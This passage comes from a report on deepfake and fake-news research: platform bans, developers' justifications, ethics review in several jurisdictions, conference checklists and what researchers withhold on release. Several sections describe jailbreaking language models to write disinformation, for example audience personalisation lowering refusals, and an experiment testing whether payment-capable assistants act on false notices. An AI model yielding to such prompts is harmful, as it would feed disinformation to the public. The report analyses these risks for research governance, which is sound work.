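Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people that spring. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) dates the ban to April, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) to May. Both cite the news outlet 404 Media, which found that users had saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already forbade content published without the consent of the people it represented. The re-uploaded models would be about one in seven of those Hawkins and colleagues had counted a few months earlier, although the two counts may not cover the same models.

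Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 image generators that openly advertised a use the sites prohibit or restrict. Many of them moved from Civitai to an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. About 12% of all the models in the study were still available through that archive after their original site had banned them. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they followed links from 4chan. Nearly all links to sexual models led to one archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63% of the models there at least once.

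These percentages do not measure how often removal fails, because both studies began with models that researchers could still find and so excluded any that had vanished completely. A better test would begin with a list of removed models and check how many were still available elsewhere.

There are also signs that the ban caused difficulties. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a different 4chan board between June and November 2025. One user complained that, since the ban, members had to make new models privately and models of certain celebrities were hard to find. Mentions of tools and models on the board rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare this rise with earlier levels.

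*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests in which Civitai users offered payment for content or models, and identified 323 requests for deepfakes. Its data end in January 2025, before the ban, and it is also unclear what happened to Civitai's paying customers afterwards.

The website MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill against publishing intimate deepfakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) investigated whether deepfake sharing then declined on three other websites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how many posts the deepfake sections would have received without the bill and the closure, a method called synthetic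 control.

Over the next 23 weeks, 4chan's adult request board received about 3,300 more posts a week than estimated, and the deepfake section of another site received about 740 more. On a third site, posts tagged as AI-generated exceeded the estimate by about 100 a week, while the number of posts tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

Sharing increased on these sites, but the study cannot establish that MrDeepFakes' former users caused the increase. On one site the rise began in March, before the bill passed. Generators were also becoming easier to use, which could have increased deepfake posts without affecting the sections used for comparison. Because nobody measured how much activity ended when MrDeepFakes closed, the total across all sites may have risen or fallen.

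Cui and colleagues conclude that model-sharing sites should concentrate on preventing harmful uploads instead of deleting them later. The equivalent for a research team is to consider misuse before publishing.

### How developers justify releasing deepfake tools

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven members of an open-source project that makes face-swapping software. The project publicly opposed unethical uses and banned discussion of sexual content from its forums, but its leaders felt they could do little about what people did with the program.

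They partly blamed their licence, the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to use the software for any purpose. Contributors thought it was too late to change the licence without rewriting the whole program. But the current leaders had chosen it themselves, and under it they were still free to choose which features to develop and whom to help. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from automatic crash reports, and overlooked these uses because the reports helped improve the software.

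Many project members believed deepfake technology would spread whatever they did, and said people would use another project if theirs shut down. The MrDeepFakes study partly supports them, since MrDeepFakes members had several programs to choose from. But those members preferred DeepFaceLab because it worked better, ran on cheaper hardware and had a developer who did not object to sexual uses. A developer's decisions can therefore affect how easy abuse is, even when alternatives exist.

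Some interviewees compared their software to Photoshop, or to paint, whose manufacturer is not responsible for an offensive picture. The comparison is reasonable for a general image editor but much weaker for a model trained to depict one named woman without her consent, like many on Civitai. It is also less convincing when a program's developers belong to a community that uses it for abuse, as DeepFaceLab's apparently did.

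The members' most practical argument was that safeguards would backfire. Because the code was public, someone could remove a filter and publish the result, and users might then switch to a version whose developers had no ethical rules. The forks of Roop show that this concern was realistic. But one member pointed out that many people who want to make abusive videos have little interest in how the software works, and thought restrictions would stop a lot of them. Whether he was right depends on how easily they can find a modified copy. A filter will stop very few people on a forum that links to several copies, but someone working alone may give up.

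The leaders relied mainly on refusing technical help to people with sexual projects. Han and colleagues doubt that this works, because MrDeepFakes provided its own support. Its members answered 81% of the question threads, with a median wait of 3.4 hours. Teaching also seems to matter on 4chan, where Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who began posting sexual deepfakes after first taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had previously interacted with people who shared tools or instructions. The most committed users may well have sought out teachers, so this does not show that the teaching caused them to start. Refusing help does at least keep a project's own developers from teaching them.

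Other members argued that familiarity with deepfakes would teach the public not to trust every video. Such distrust might reduce the damage from a fake political speech, but it does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. Han and colleagues note that viewers often know these videos are fake and do not care, and that victims suffer emotional and financial harm however realistic the video is.

Tools that work from a single photograph have now removed much of the difficulty of making a realistic deepfake. Some thought that this difficulty was itself a safeguard, which was more plausible in 2022. The average advertised price for a custom video on MrDeepFakes was $87.50, which suggests that many buyers could not make one themselves.

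### Why there is less evidence about fake news text

These studies cover images and videos, and they found little political misuse. Of the 1,942 people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues classed 43 as geopolitical figures. Wang and colleagues found 20 models advertised for political misinformation, compared with 935 for imitating real people. Both figures are weak evidence of how common political fakes are. MrDeepFakes was a pornography site, and someone planning a political hoax could use a general image generator or a model of a particular politician, neither of which need be advertised for misinformation.

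The interviews by Widder and colleagues include one possible case of political misuse. A project leader discussed the likelihood that somebody had used the group's software to try to influence an election, and said that the people responsible would otherwise have found another program. The account describes a probable use, and does not identify the election or show whether the attempt had any effect. It also concerns video, not text.

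OpenAI found minimal signs of misuse of its text generator GPT-2 while releasing it in stages. This early evidence is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 wrote much worse than current models and few people then had experience with such tools.

Finding no misuse is more reassuring the more likely the search was to detect it. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that propagandists have used a certain generator. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9% if the search would detect 90% of such cases, but only to about 47% if it would detect 10%. OpenAI's monitoring of public forums probably had a detection rate closer to 90% for hobbyists who boasted online and closer to 10% for a government propaganda office.

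It is also difficult to tell which generator produced a piece of text. The detectors that Vykopal and colleagues tested estimate whether a machine wrote an article, not which machine. An investigator would usually need a leaked document, a seized computer or a careless mistake to identify the model. A company that runs a chatbot can examine its users' accounts and requests, but it has no such records for someone who runs Grover or Vicuna on a private computer. Reports by AI companies will therefore tend to contain more examples of propagandists using commercial services, even if others use downloaded models just as often.

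Propagandists probably seldom use academic text generators. Vykopal and colleagues showed that existing models write misleading articles cheaply and with few refusals, so a propagandist would gain little by installing an older research model that writes worse.

A sexual deepfake must resemble a particular person, and mainstream commercial services often try to block such requests, so downloadable tools offer something that is otherwise hard to get. The maker also doesn't have to persuade anyone that the result is real. But a political article achieves little unless people read it and at least some believe it or pass it on, so a propagandist may be limited more by audience size than by the supply of text.

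These differences are a reason to treat the two kinds of research separately. A team releasing a face-swapping program should expect some people to use it for sexual abuse, because people have already used similar programs that way. A team releasing an ordinary text generator has less reason to expect propagandists to choose its model over others, but it should not treat the lack of known cases of misuse as proof of safety.

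## Who reviews this research before it is published?

A team that makes or detects fakes may have to justify its plans to an ethics board, a funder and a conference before it publishes anything. Each reviews the project at a different time and may examine different parts of it. The university team imagined earlier, which alters several thousand news photographs and captions and trains a detector on them, could face all three reviews. Suppose it also pays annotators to describe the changes, tests how many ordinary readers the fakes deceive, and plans to release the dataset, the detector and the code that made the fakes.

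### What a US ethics board may consider

In the United States, the team would start with its university's institutional review board. A federal regulation called the Common Rule sets out how these boards review federally conducted or supported research on people. The government's online text of the regulation, the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, says a board must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone from outside the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or halt it if it has caused participants unexpected serious harm.

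These powers cover only research on "human subjects", meaning living people about whom researchers obtain information, either by dealing with them directly or by using identifiable private information. The readers in the team's experiment are human subjects because the team is studying their judgement. The annotators may not be human subjects if the team wants to learn only about the photographs.

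Most people in the photographs would not be human subjects either. The Common Rule treats information as private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was watching or recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public. A minister at a press conference has neither expectation. If a published photograph did contain private information, an exemption for publicly available material would probably apply. The board might therefore never discuss a man whose face the team has added to a picture of a riot, although he has more to lose from the release than a reader who spends ten minutes judging pictures.

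The reader experiment might also not need full review, because brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults can be exempt. But this exemption does not cover studies that deceive participants about the research, unless the participants agree in advance to be misled. The team could not use the exemption if it presented its fakes as genuine news without such an agreement.

When a board does review a study, the Common Rule says it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A guidebook for review boards on the website of Louisiana State University's law school adds the example of memory research that might help advertisers encourage harmful habits. Using the team's code for propaganda would also be applying what the research produced, so a board would probably not consider that danger.

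The wording leaves some room for argument. Working code is more than knowledge, and somebody could misuse it the day after its release, so the harm is not really a long-range effect. But the same provision is about weighing "risks to subjects", and a voter who sees one of the fakes on social media is not a subject of the study.

The restriction is reasonable because a board that could reject a study over its effects on public policy could also suppress findings its members disliked. Board members may also know little about how propagandists choose their tools, although the Common Rule lets them invite outside experts, who cannot vote.

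University officials can partly fill the gap by rejecting a project that the board has approved. Boards must also have procedures for learning of unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, so they should hear if someone leaks the fakes during the study. After the release, the board may have no study left to supervise, and it has no power over copies that other people have downloaded.

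### Review as a condition of funding

Since 2020 Stanford University has run a separate review for risks that its institutional review board does not cover. According to CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*, a description by a Stanford research centre, researchers first attach a short statement to their grant application, naming the project's main risks to society and explaining how its design will reduce them. The funder judges the applications on merit and passes only those it wants to support to a panel of academics from several disciplines, who review the statements.

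The panel may point out risks that the researchers missed or ask for stronger safeguards, and the researchers revise their plans in response. They have a strong incentive to take part. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) reports that in the first year, which covered 41 proposals, researchers could not receive money from a major AI funding programme until they had completed the process.

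By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that "motivated misuse" was raised as a risk in 61% of its projects, second only to bias, at 80%. These figures come from people who run or study the review, and they measure how often concerns were raised, not whether harms were prevented. Still, they suggest that deliberate misuse is a common concern in AI research, at least at Stanford.

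One team wanted to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While filling in the statement, the researchers used the examples in the template and realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel asked for more, so they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel for help, which led the panel to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

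A similar panel could ask the imagined team why it needs to release the code that made the fakes, and whether the dataset alone would be enough for other researchers. At the grant stage the team can still change its design easily, but nobody knows yet how convincing the fakes will be or whether the code will produce images that evade existing detectors. A second review before release would catch problems that the panel could only guess at earlier. A team funded elsewhere could also avoid the panel, because the panel's power comes from the grant.

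In its *Ethics statement examples*, Britain's Economic and Social Research Council asks funding applicants to consider risks to people outside the study, including risks from publicity and later reuse of the data. If reviewers find the ethics statement inadequate, the council may reject the proposal or attach a condition to the award.

### How the European Union screens for misuse

The European Union asks about misuse more directly. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must assess their own projects using the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021). One question is whether an AI system could harm society, including democracy and the media, through its intended use or "plausible alternative uses". The imagined team would have to answer yes, then justify the need for the technology, assess the risks and describe its precautions for each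 stage, including after deployment.

The Commission also warns that some AI systems may be inherently problematic, including those that risk deceiving people or seriously damaging social institutions, for instance by misinforming the public. A program that makes fake news photographs comes close to that description even if it is meant to train a detector, so the team would need to explain why it could not build the detector another way.

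To reduce the risk of misuse, the Commission suggests publishing only part of the results, using dummy data or appointing an independent ethics adviser. Dummy data would be of little use here, because a detector trained on unrealistic fakes would learn to look for the wrong signs. Partial publication is more practical. For example, the team could publish its findings and the detector but withhold the code that made the fakes.

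The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) divides checks for misuse between two reviews. Applicants must tell the security reviewers about technology that criminals or terrorists could adapt, and the ethics reviewers about other kinds of potential misuse. A project on misinformation tools could fall under either review, since the same code might help a fraudster forge a photograph or a political activist discredit an opponent. The reviewers' requirements can become part of the grant agreement, and a team that breaches them may lose some or all of its funding.

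According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation for applicants (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), ethics experts screen the proposals on the funder's main and reserve lists. They clear those without ethics issues and flag the rest, and they can require a team to appoint an independent adviser. If the issues are serious or complex, at least four outside experts carry out a fuller assessment and may set conditions for the grant. They cannot declare a proposal unacceptable without a second assessment, which happens only in exceptional cases.

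The imagined team might not get the fuller assessment. Fernandez-Ranada's examples of serious or complex issues include profiling people, deceiving participants in harmful ways and moving sensitive data to countries with weak protection. These are mostly risks to the people researchers study or whose data they use. A screener who relied on these examples, which are not a complete list, could flag the team's handling of personal data but pay much less attention to what strangers might do with its code.

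The presentation dates from March 2026 but still directs applicants to the Commission's July 2021 guide, which predates the AI Act. The guide for Eurostars, a smaller European programme, has changed more often. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) records that its editors added information about the Act in 2023 and again in 2025.

### The AI Act's exemption for research

The AI Act gives regulators little say over academic work before release. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The imagined team could therefore build its generator and test it in the laboratory without complying with the Act.

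The generator's legal position would be less certain after release. If the team let anyone use the generator for any purpose, it would have trouble arguing that the tool existed solely for research. A research-only licence would support that argument, but it would not protect a company that put the generator into a commercial app. The Act also exempts open-source systems, but not those covered by its transparency rules, which include the duty to disclose deepfakes.

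The research exemption applies only to duties under the AI Act. A team that qualifies must still meet its funder's requirements and comply with data protection law. The Commission's ethics reviewers can also set conditions for a project that the Act does not regulate.

### China's review of systems that can sway opinion

In China, the duty to review research applies regardless of who funds it. Its earlier rules for science in general already required ethics review of AI models that could manipulate public opinion, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On 20 March 2026 ten government departments adopted trial measures specifically for AI, as Digital Policy Alert's *China* records. Universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI must set up their own ethics committees, according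 to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026).

Some projects need more than the committee's approval. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* lists three kinds of high-risk work, including developing models and applications "capable of shaping public opinion or steering social consciousness". The authorities must organise a second review of such projects by experts before a final decision, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*. Approved projects then face further checks, usually at least once a year. An earlier draft would have required checks every six months for high-risk work, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*.

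An organisation may also pay a local service centre to review its work. A centre that reviews a project cannot also re-examine it, so that the second opinion is independent, as Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* notes. Companies have another reason to comply, because they must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm with the government, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

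The imagined team's generator could well count as high-risk, because the category depends on what a system can do and not on why someone built it. The dataset is harder to classify because it is neither a model nor an application. The detector might count as high-risk if a platform used it to decide which news people saw.

Chinese reviewers can consider the effects that US boards must ignore, but their aims are also political. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, describes one purpose of the reviews as confirming that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A reviewer with that aim could object to a dataset of official propaganda but accept a tool for producing it. The US restriction avoids this danger but leaves misuse for someone else to consider.

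### What conferences ask authors

The team finishes its research before it submits the paper. Many conferences on language technology belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and share a peer-review system called ACL Rolling Review. Authors must complete its Responsible NLP Research checklist, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". If they answer "yes", they give the section of the paper that contains the information, and if they answer "no", they explain why it is missing or supply it. Four of the questions are most relevant to the imagined project.

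| Subject | Wording | What the team would need to report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" | How someone could misuse the fakes, the code or the detector, and what the team has done about it |
| Licence | Did the authors discuss "the license or terms for use and / or distribution of any artifacts"? | The news publishers' terms and the terms of the team's own release |
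| Identifiable people | Did they discuss how they checked for material that "names or uniquely identifies individual people", and how they protected it? | Which people appear in the photographs, and why the team could not anonymise them all |
| Ethics approval | "Was the data collection protocol approved (or determined exempt) by an ethics review board?" | The board's decision about the annotators and the reader experiment |

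The accompanying guidance gives disinformation as an example of a risk and gated release as one way to reduce it. It also says that approval from an ethics board does not excuse authors from discussing the effects of their work on society. In principle, the conference therefore considers these effects, which a US board has to leave out of its review.

But the question is whether the authors discussed the risks, not whether the risks are acceptable. Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it, but ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without full review if their authors systematically fail to give section numbers or reasons.

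NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, uses a 2025 checklist to ask whether a paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators and scraped datasets. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, has required every submission to discuss ethics since 2025. Its reviewers can object to a study even if a university ethics board has approved it.

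Kaffee and colleagues wanted conferences to ask about dual use more explicitly. They surveyed people who work in natural language processing and found that most spent little time considering how others might misuse their work, and that their institutions often gave them inadequate support. They therefore wrote a short checklist that conferences could add to their existing ones. It includes a question about whether an artefact could help someone manipulate people, for instance by spreading disinformation. Such a direct question is harder to dismiss than a general one about risk, particularly for a team whose dataset consists of fake news.

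In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, recommended that conferences set up a separate review for papers with potentially harmful consequences. It also wanted research leaders to consider those consequences earlier, while a project could still change. The ACL conferences now have an ethics review, but only a small share of papers go through it.

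### How a flagged paper moves through ethics review

Any reviewer or editor of an ACL paper can flag it for ethics review. According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, the system then notifies the conference's ethics chairs, who decide whether the concern deserves a full review. Many flags go no further, often because the person who raised them gave no reason.

If the chairs decide a paper needs a full review, they assign one ethics reviewer, who ignores its technical merits and looks for harm beyond the field's current norms. The reviewer should connect each problem to the ACL code of ethics, rather than to the laws of one country, and suggest what the authors could do about it. The conference can reject the paper or accept it on condition that the authors make changes. Ordinary reviewers may also recommend rejection on ethical grounds without waiting for the ethics committee.

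About 4% of past submissions received a full ethics review, and ACL recommends planning for 5%, but its formula for recruiting ethics reviewers provides enough people to review only 2% to 3%. For a conference with 5,000 submissions, the formula gives 40 to 60 reviewers. At an average of 2.5 papers per reviewer, reviewing 4% of the submissions would take 80.

The imagined team's paper would not automatically be among those 4%. ACL tells reviewers that a dataset for detecting misinformation does not need a full review just because someone might misuse it. A review may be justified if the work involves marginalised communities or exposes annotators to traumatic material. Limiting reviews saves time for harder cases, but both examples of work that may justify one concern people who take part in the research or belong to the groups it studies.

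Reviewers have a better reason to flag the paper because the team plans to release its generator code. ACL's list of ethical issues includes failing to consider how applications of the research could harm society. But the same document advises committee chairs to consider only ethical issues in how the authors carried out the research. The document combines advice from several sources, which may explain the inconsistency. A chair who followed the narrower advice would not consider misuse, much as a US ethics board does not.

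After a full review, a reviewer can recommend withholding artefacts. One of ACL's example reviews concerns a system that could reveal, or wrongly claim, that someone is gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to prevent the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. A reviewer of the imagined project might ask for less, for example that the team withhold only the code that made the fakes. That would achieve little if the team had already put the code online with a draft of the paper.

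ACL also recommends assigning papers to ethics reviewers from other countries, because a reviewer's government or employer might apply pressure. This seems particularly sensible for misinformation research, since a reviewer could face such pressure over a dataset of their own government's propaganda.

### Do checklists make authors think?

In June 2025 ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's review system, announced that it would publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the association's main conferences. It hoped that authors would think more carefully if others could see their answers (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

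Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted and analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 checklists. Of these checklists, 1,809 were for papers in the main programme and 1,405 for papers in Findings, a companion publication for work that is often narrower. They checked a sample of 71 papers against the original forms and found only three errors in 2,911 items. The extracted answers are therefore reliable, but some of the conclusions that Jinnath and Zhao draw from them are not.

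They claim that 53% of authors in the main programme dismissed the potential risks of their work. That would be about 959 papers, but elsewhere they count only 223 cases (12%) in which authors answered "no" to the question about risks. The larger figure apparently includes everyone who did not answer "yes", most of whom would have marked the question "not applicable".

About half of the papers did not report a discussion of risks. Some of their authors probably dismissed the question without much thought. Others may have written about abstract topics with no obvious harmful use, and ACL Rolling Review itself expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application. A "no" is also ambiguous, because the question is whether the authors discussed risks, not whether any exist.

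Authors can leave questions on the checklist unanswered, and the published forms mark these with a symbol. The risk question is blank in *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the form for a paper at a later ACL conference. Jinnath and Zhao sort all answers into "yes", "no" and "not applicable", so it is unclear how they treated any blanks.

Jinnath and Zhao also report that 44.9% of the main programme's explanations for "no" answers were poor. They judged this only by length, counting explanations of more than ten words as adequate, those of ten words or fewer as brief, and the rest as empty. Of 2,074 explanations, 721 were brief and 213 were empty. The empty ones are inadequate, but a short explanation can be good, as they acknowledge.

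An answer can also score well on word count without explaining anything. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their paper on automated fact-checking, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) answered "no" to the risk question and wrote "We do not see any potential risks of our work". This ten-word answer would count as brief. One more word would make it count as adequate, but readers would still not know whether the authors had considered, say, a censor using the system to find claims to suppress.

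Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a more revealing reason for their "no". Their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, for a benchmark for detecting unusual text, describes the work as intended for the public release of benchmark data. Their benchmark may well be harmless, but for the imagined team, releasing benchmark data publicly is exactly what creates the risk.

A "yes" can be just as uninformative. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues (2026) answered the risk question with "yes" and only a section name, "Limitations". This follows the instructions, and the section may contain a good discussion. But Jinnath and Zhao found that some papers with similar answers discussed only technical weaknesses in that section. A reviewer has to read the section to find out, and some forms make that laborious; the worst referred more than 40 times to fewer than five sections.

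Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 of the main programme's checklists, or 15.5%, the authors said that a whole group of questions did not apply, then answered "yes" to one of them. They might say that they had not used or created any artefacts, then say that they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao give 6% in their summary, but the detailed count supports 15.5%. The form's design is partly responsible, since it could disable questions that no longer apply, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

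Their claim that authors neglect ethics more than technical reporting is less convincing. They measure compliance by how often authors answer "yes", and authors did so far less often for the questions about annotators and participants than for most others. But a paper that involved no annotators or participants should not report an ethics board's approval. Counting its "not applicable" as non-compliance makes researchers look less responsible than they are.

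Authors may also have a reason to answer "yes" when they shouldn't. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and have more to report, but an author who knows about the pattern could reasonably doubt the assurance that an honest "no" will do no harm. The same study found that some authors gave the same answer to every question.

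Checklists are meant to prompt authors to think, and ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read its checklist early for that reason. *ConfReady* (2025), which describes a program that helps authors complete such forms, presents checklists as a way to improve the writing of a paper, but acknowledges that authors' answers do not always match what their papers contain. ACL's ethics committee is more sceptical about ethics checklists and declined to write its own, because authors might think that ticking every box made their research ethical.

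The EMNLP forms cannot settle the matter. They come only from accepted papers, and they record what authors wrote at the end of a project, not whether reading the questions earlier led someone to remove private photographs or keep a generator unreleased. Jinnath and Zhao also could not tell whether publishing the answers made authors more careful, because they had no earlier set of forms for comparison. Authors submit to the shared review system before they choose a conference, so some may have completed their forms before they knew that anyone else would read them.

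The Stanford team's chemical tool is a clearer example of a form changing a project. The template helped the researchers notice a danger, but a panel then read their answer, asked for more and could advise the funder if it remained dissatisfied. By contrast, an EMNLP author who leaves an explanation empty may hear nothing. Jinnath and Zhao propose that conferences refuse empty explanations, set a minimum word count and have reviewers look harder at answers about risk. Closer review is more promising than a word count, because authors can easily pad a sentence but would find it harder to satisfy a reviewer who asked how they planned to stop people from reposting their fakes.

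## What do researchers hold back when they publish?

Reviewers can ask for safeguards, but the authors usually decide what to publish with a paper. They have to weigh the risk of misuse against the need for replication, in which another team repeats a study to see whether the result holds. In eight projects from 2022 to 2026, researchers made this choice very differently, even within the same institute.

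Four of the projects concern written news. *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022) describes a generator that replaces one sentence of a genuine article with a false one, and often adds propaganda, to produce training data for detectors. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite real news as fake for a dataset called F3. Vykopal and colleagues published their test of ten language models in 2023. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, December 2024) extended that test to false articles written for particular audiences, such as parents or European conservatives.

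The other four projects date from 2026. *FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani) presents a detector that looks for signs of manipulative writing instead of checking facts. *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues) presents ALADDIN, a program that puts one person's face onto a photograph of someone else. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues) tests whether AI assistants that can make payments and send messages would act on false notices. For *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues assembled genuine and altered articles in English, Russian and Kazakh and turned them into synthetic speech to study spoken news.

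| Project | Date | Released | Withheld or restricted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and McKeown | 2022 | Detector code and 2,256 articles, half of them fake | Generator | Political manipulation, false medical or financial advice, fabricated legal evidence |
| Lucas and colleagues (F3) | 2023 | Code, prompts and machine-written texts | Original real-world misinformation | To minimise harmful use |
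| Vykopal and colleagues | 2023 | Code, prompts and 1,200 texts | None of the main artefacts | Secrecy would not stop anyone |
| Zugecova and colleagues | December 2024 | Analysis code; 2,268 texts on request | Prompts and generation code | Others could easily reuse the best prompts for any false story |
| Spitale and Germani (FakeSpotter) | 2026 | Description of the method | Prompts, scoring rules, thresholds, feature weights and model files, with access case by case | Deceivers could learn to evade the detector |
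| Shchekotov and colleagues (ALADDIN) | 2026 | Detector for ALADDIN's own images, then code | Weights, for approved research only | Defenders need realistic fakes, but others could misuse the program |
| Kanaan and colleagues | 2026 | Protocol, scoring rules and analysis code (promised) | False notices, on request only | To minimise misuse |
| Aristombayeva and colleagues | 2026 | Prompts and machine-written fakes; links and labels for the rest | Text of source articles and of real fakes | Copyright, and to avoid recirculating fakes |

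All six projects that produced collections of false texts share them, four for download and two on request. Sharing the texts makes some sense, because each can spread only one story, whereas a prompt or a generator can produce any number of new ones. But the teams disagree about which is safer to release. Lucas and colleagues published prompts that got past a model's safeguards and withheld false stories that had already circulated, while Zugecova and colleagues withheld the prompts and shared the stories.

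### Generators that others can rebuild

Researchers can withhold a generator and still let others test their main claim. Huang and McKeown's is that detectors recognise human-written fake news better after training on the articles they generated than after training on the output of earlier generators. Another team can test this with the released articles and detector code, and could also settle a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract reports gains of 3.62 to 7.69 percentage points in F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms in one figure, but the results table labels the same numbers as AUC. If the table is right, the best detector scored about 65%, where guessing would score 50%, so the detectors remained weak even though the training data helped.

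Outsiders can't check the generator. Huang and McKeown report that an extra training step reduced the share of supposedly false sentences that only restated the original, from 7.8% to 3.2%. A team would have to rebuild the system to confirm that or to produce training articles in another language. The paper names the language model, the public datasets and many of the settings, so a skilled team could make a close copy. Withholding the generator mostly stops people who couldn't follow such a description. It also conflicts with the paper's list of appropriate uses, which includes researchers using the generator to make harder training data.

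The threats that Huang and McKeown named were more serious in 2022 than they are now. In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues found that general-purpose models would write convincing false articles on request, with invented evidence. After that, withholding the older generator prevented little, but researchers who wanted to study it still had to rebuild it.

ALADDIN's weights are even easier to replace, because Shchekotov and colleagues published the code that produces them. The program adapts an existing image generator, FLUX, and learns from face collections that researchers commonly use. The main stage of training took about 4.5 hours on four H100 processors, which would cost about $90 at an assumed rental price of $5 an hour for each processor. A newcomer would spend more on preparing the 4.1 million training images and on failed attempts, but a fraud gang with one competent programmer could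 probably manage it. Restricting the weights is more likely to stop someone who wants a finished program.

ALADDIN mainly gives an attacker more speed. An earlier face-swapping model called APPLE, which its developers have already released, performs about as well but takes 5.80 seconds per image, compared with ALADDIN's 0.29. That difference matters much more to someone who plans to attack an identity check with thousands of faces than to someone who wants to humiliate one person.

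Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, supported the project through a donation to the researchers' university and employs one of the authors. Shchekotov and colleagues argue that defenders need training examples at least as strong as those available to attackers. Sumsub would benefit from such examples, and publicity about convincing fakes could also help it sell its services. This interest makes independent testing more valuable, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Testing would also be useful because the published figures come from single training runs, and the team used the same 1,000 pairs of images to choose which versions to report and to measure their performance. Other teams can rerun the training, and approved researchers can examine the original weights.

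The detector that the team released first is a more limited safeguard. It recognises images from ALADDIN but not deepfakes in general, and it might miss images from a version of ALADDIN retrained with different settings.

### One institute, two decisions about prompts

Vykopal and colleagues published the exact wording of their prompts. A year later, Zugecova and colleagues kept their prompts private and offered the resulting articles only to non-commercial researchers who asked. Both teams were based mainly at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava, and Dominik Macko, Ivan Srba and Robert Moro co-wrote both papers.

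Zugecova and colleagues considered sharing either the articles without the prompts or the prompts without the articles. They judged sharing the prompts more dangerous, because someone could apply the most effective ones to any false story with very little effort. Their institute's ethics board approved the publication plan, which a US board would probably have considered outside its remit.

The later prompts justify some extra caution, because the models refused about a third less often when a prompt described the intended audience in detail than when it mentioned no audience. Zugecova and colleagues therefore say that personalisation works as a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. But four of the six models refused no more than about 5% of all requests, so most users would not have needed a jailbreak. Zugecova and colleagues also cite research suggesting that messages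 aimed at narrow groups are only slightly more persuasive. They do not answer the earlier paper's argument that secrecy achieves little.

Anyone can write prompts close to the originals from the published details. The 2024 paper lists the six false stories, the model settings and the audience descriptions that went into the prompts, and the 2023 paper gives a basic instruction to build on. The papers leave out only the wording that joins these pieces. A propagandist probably wouldn't need it, because most of the models could tailor an article well even when the prompt only named the audience.

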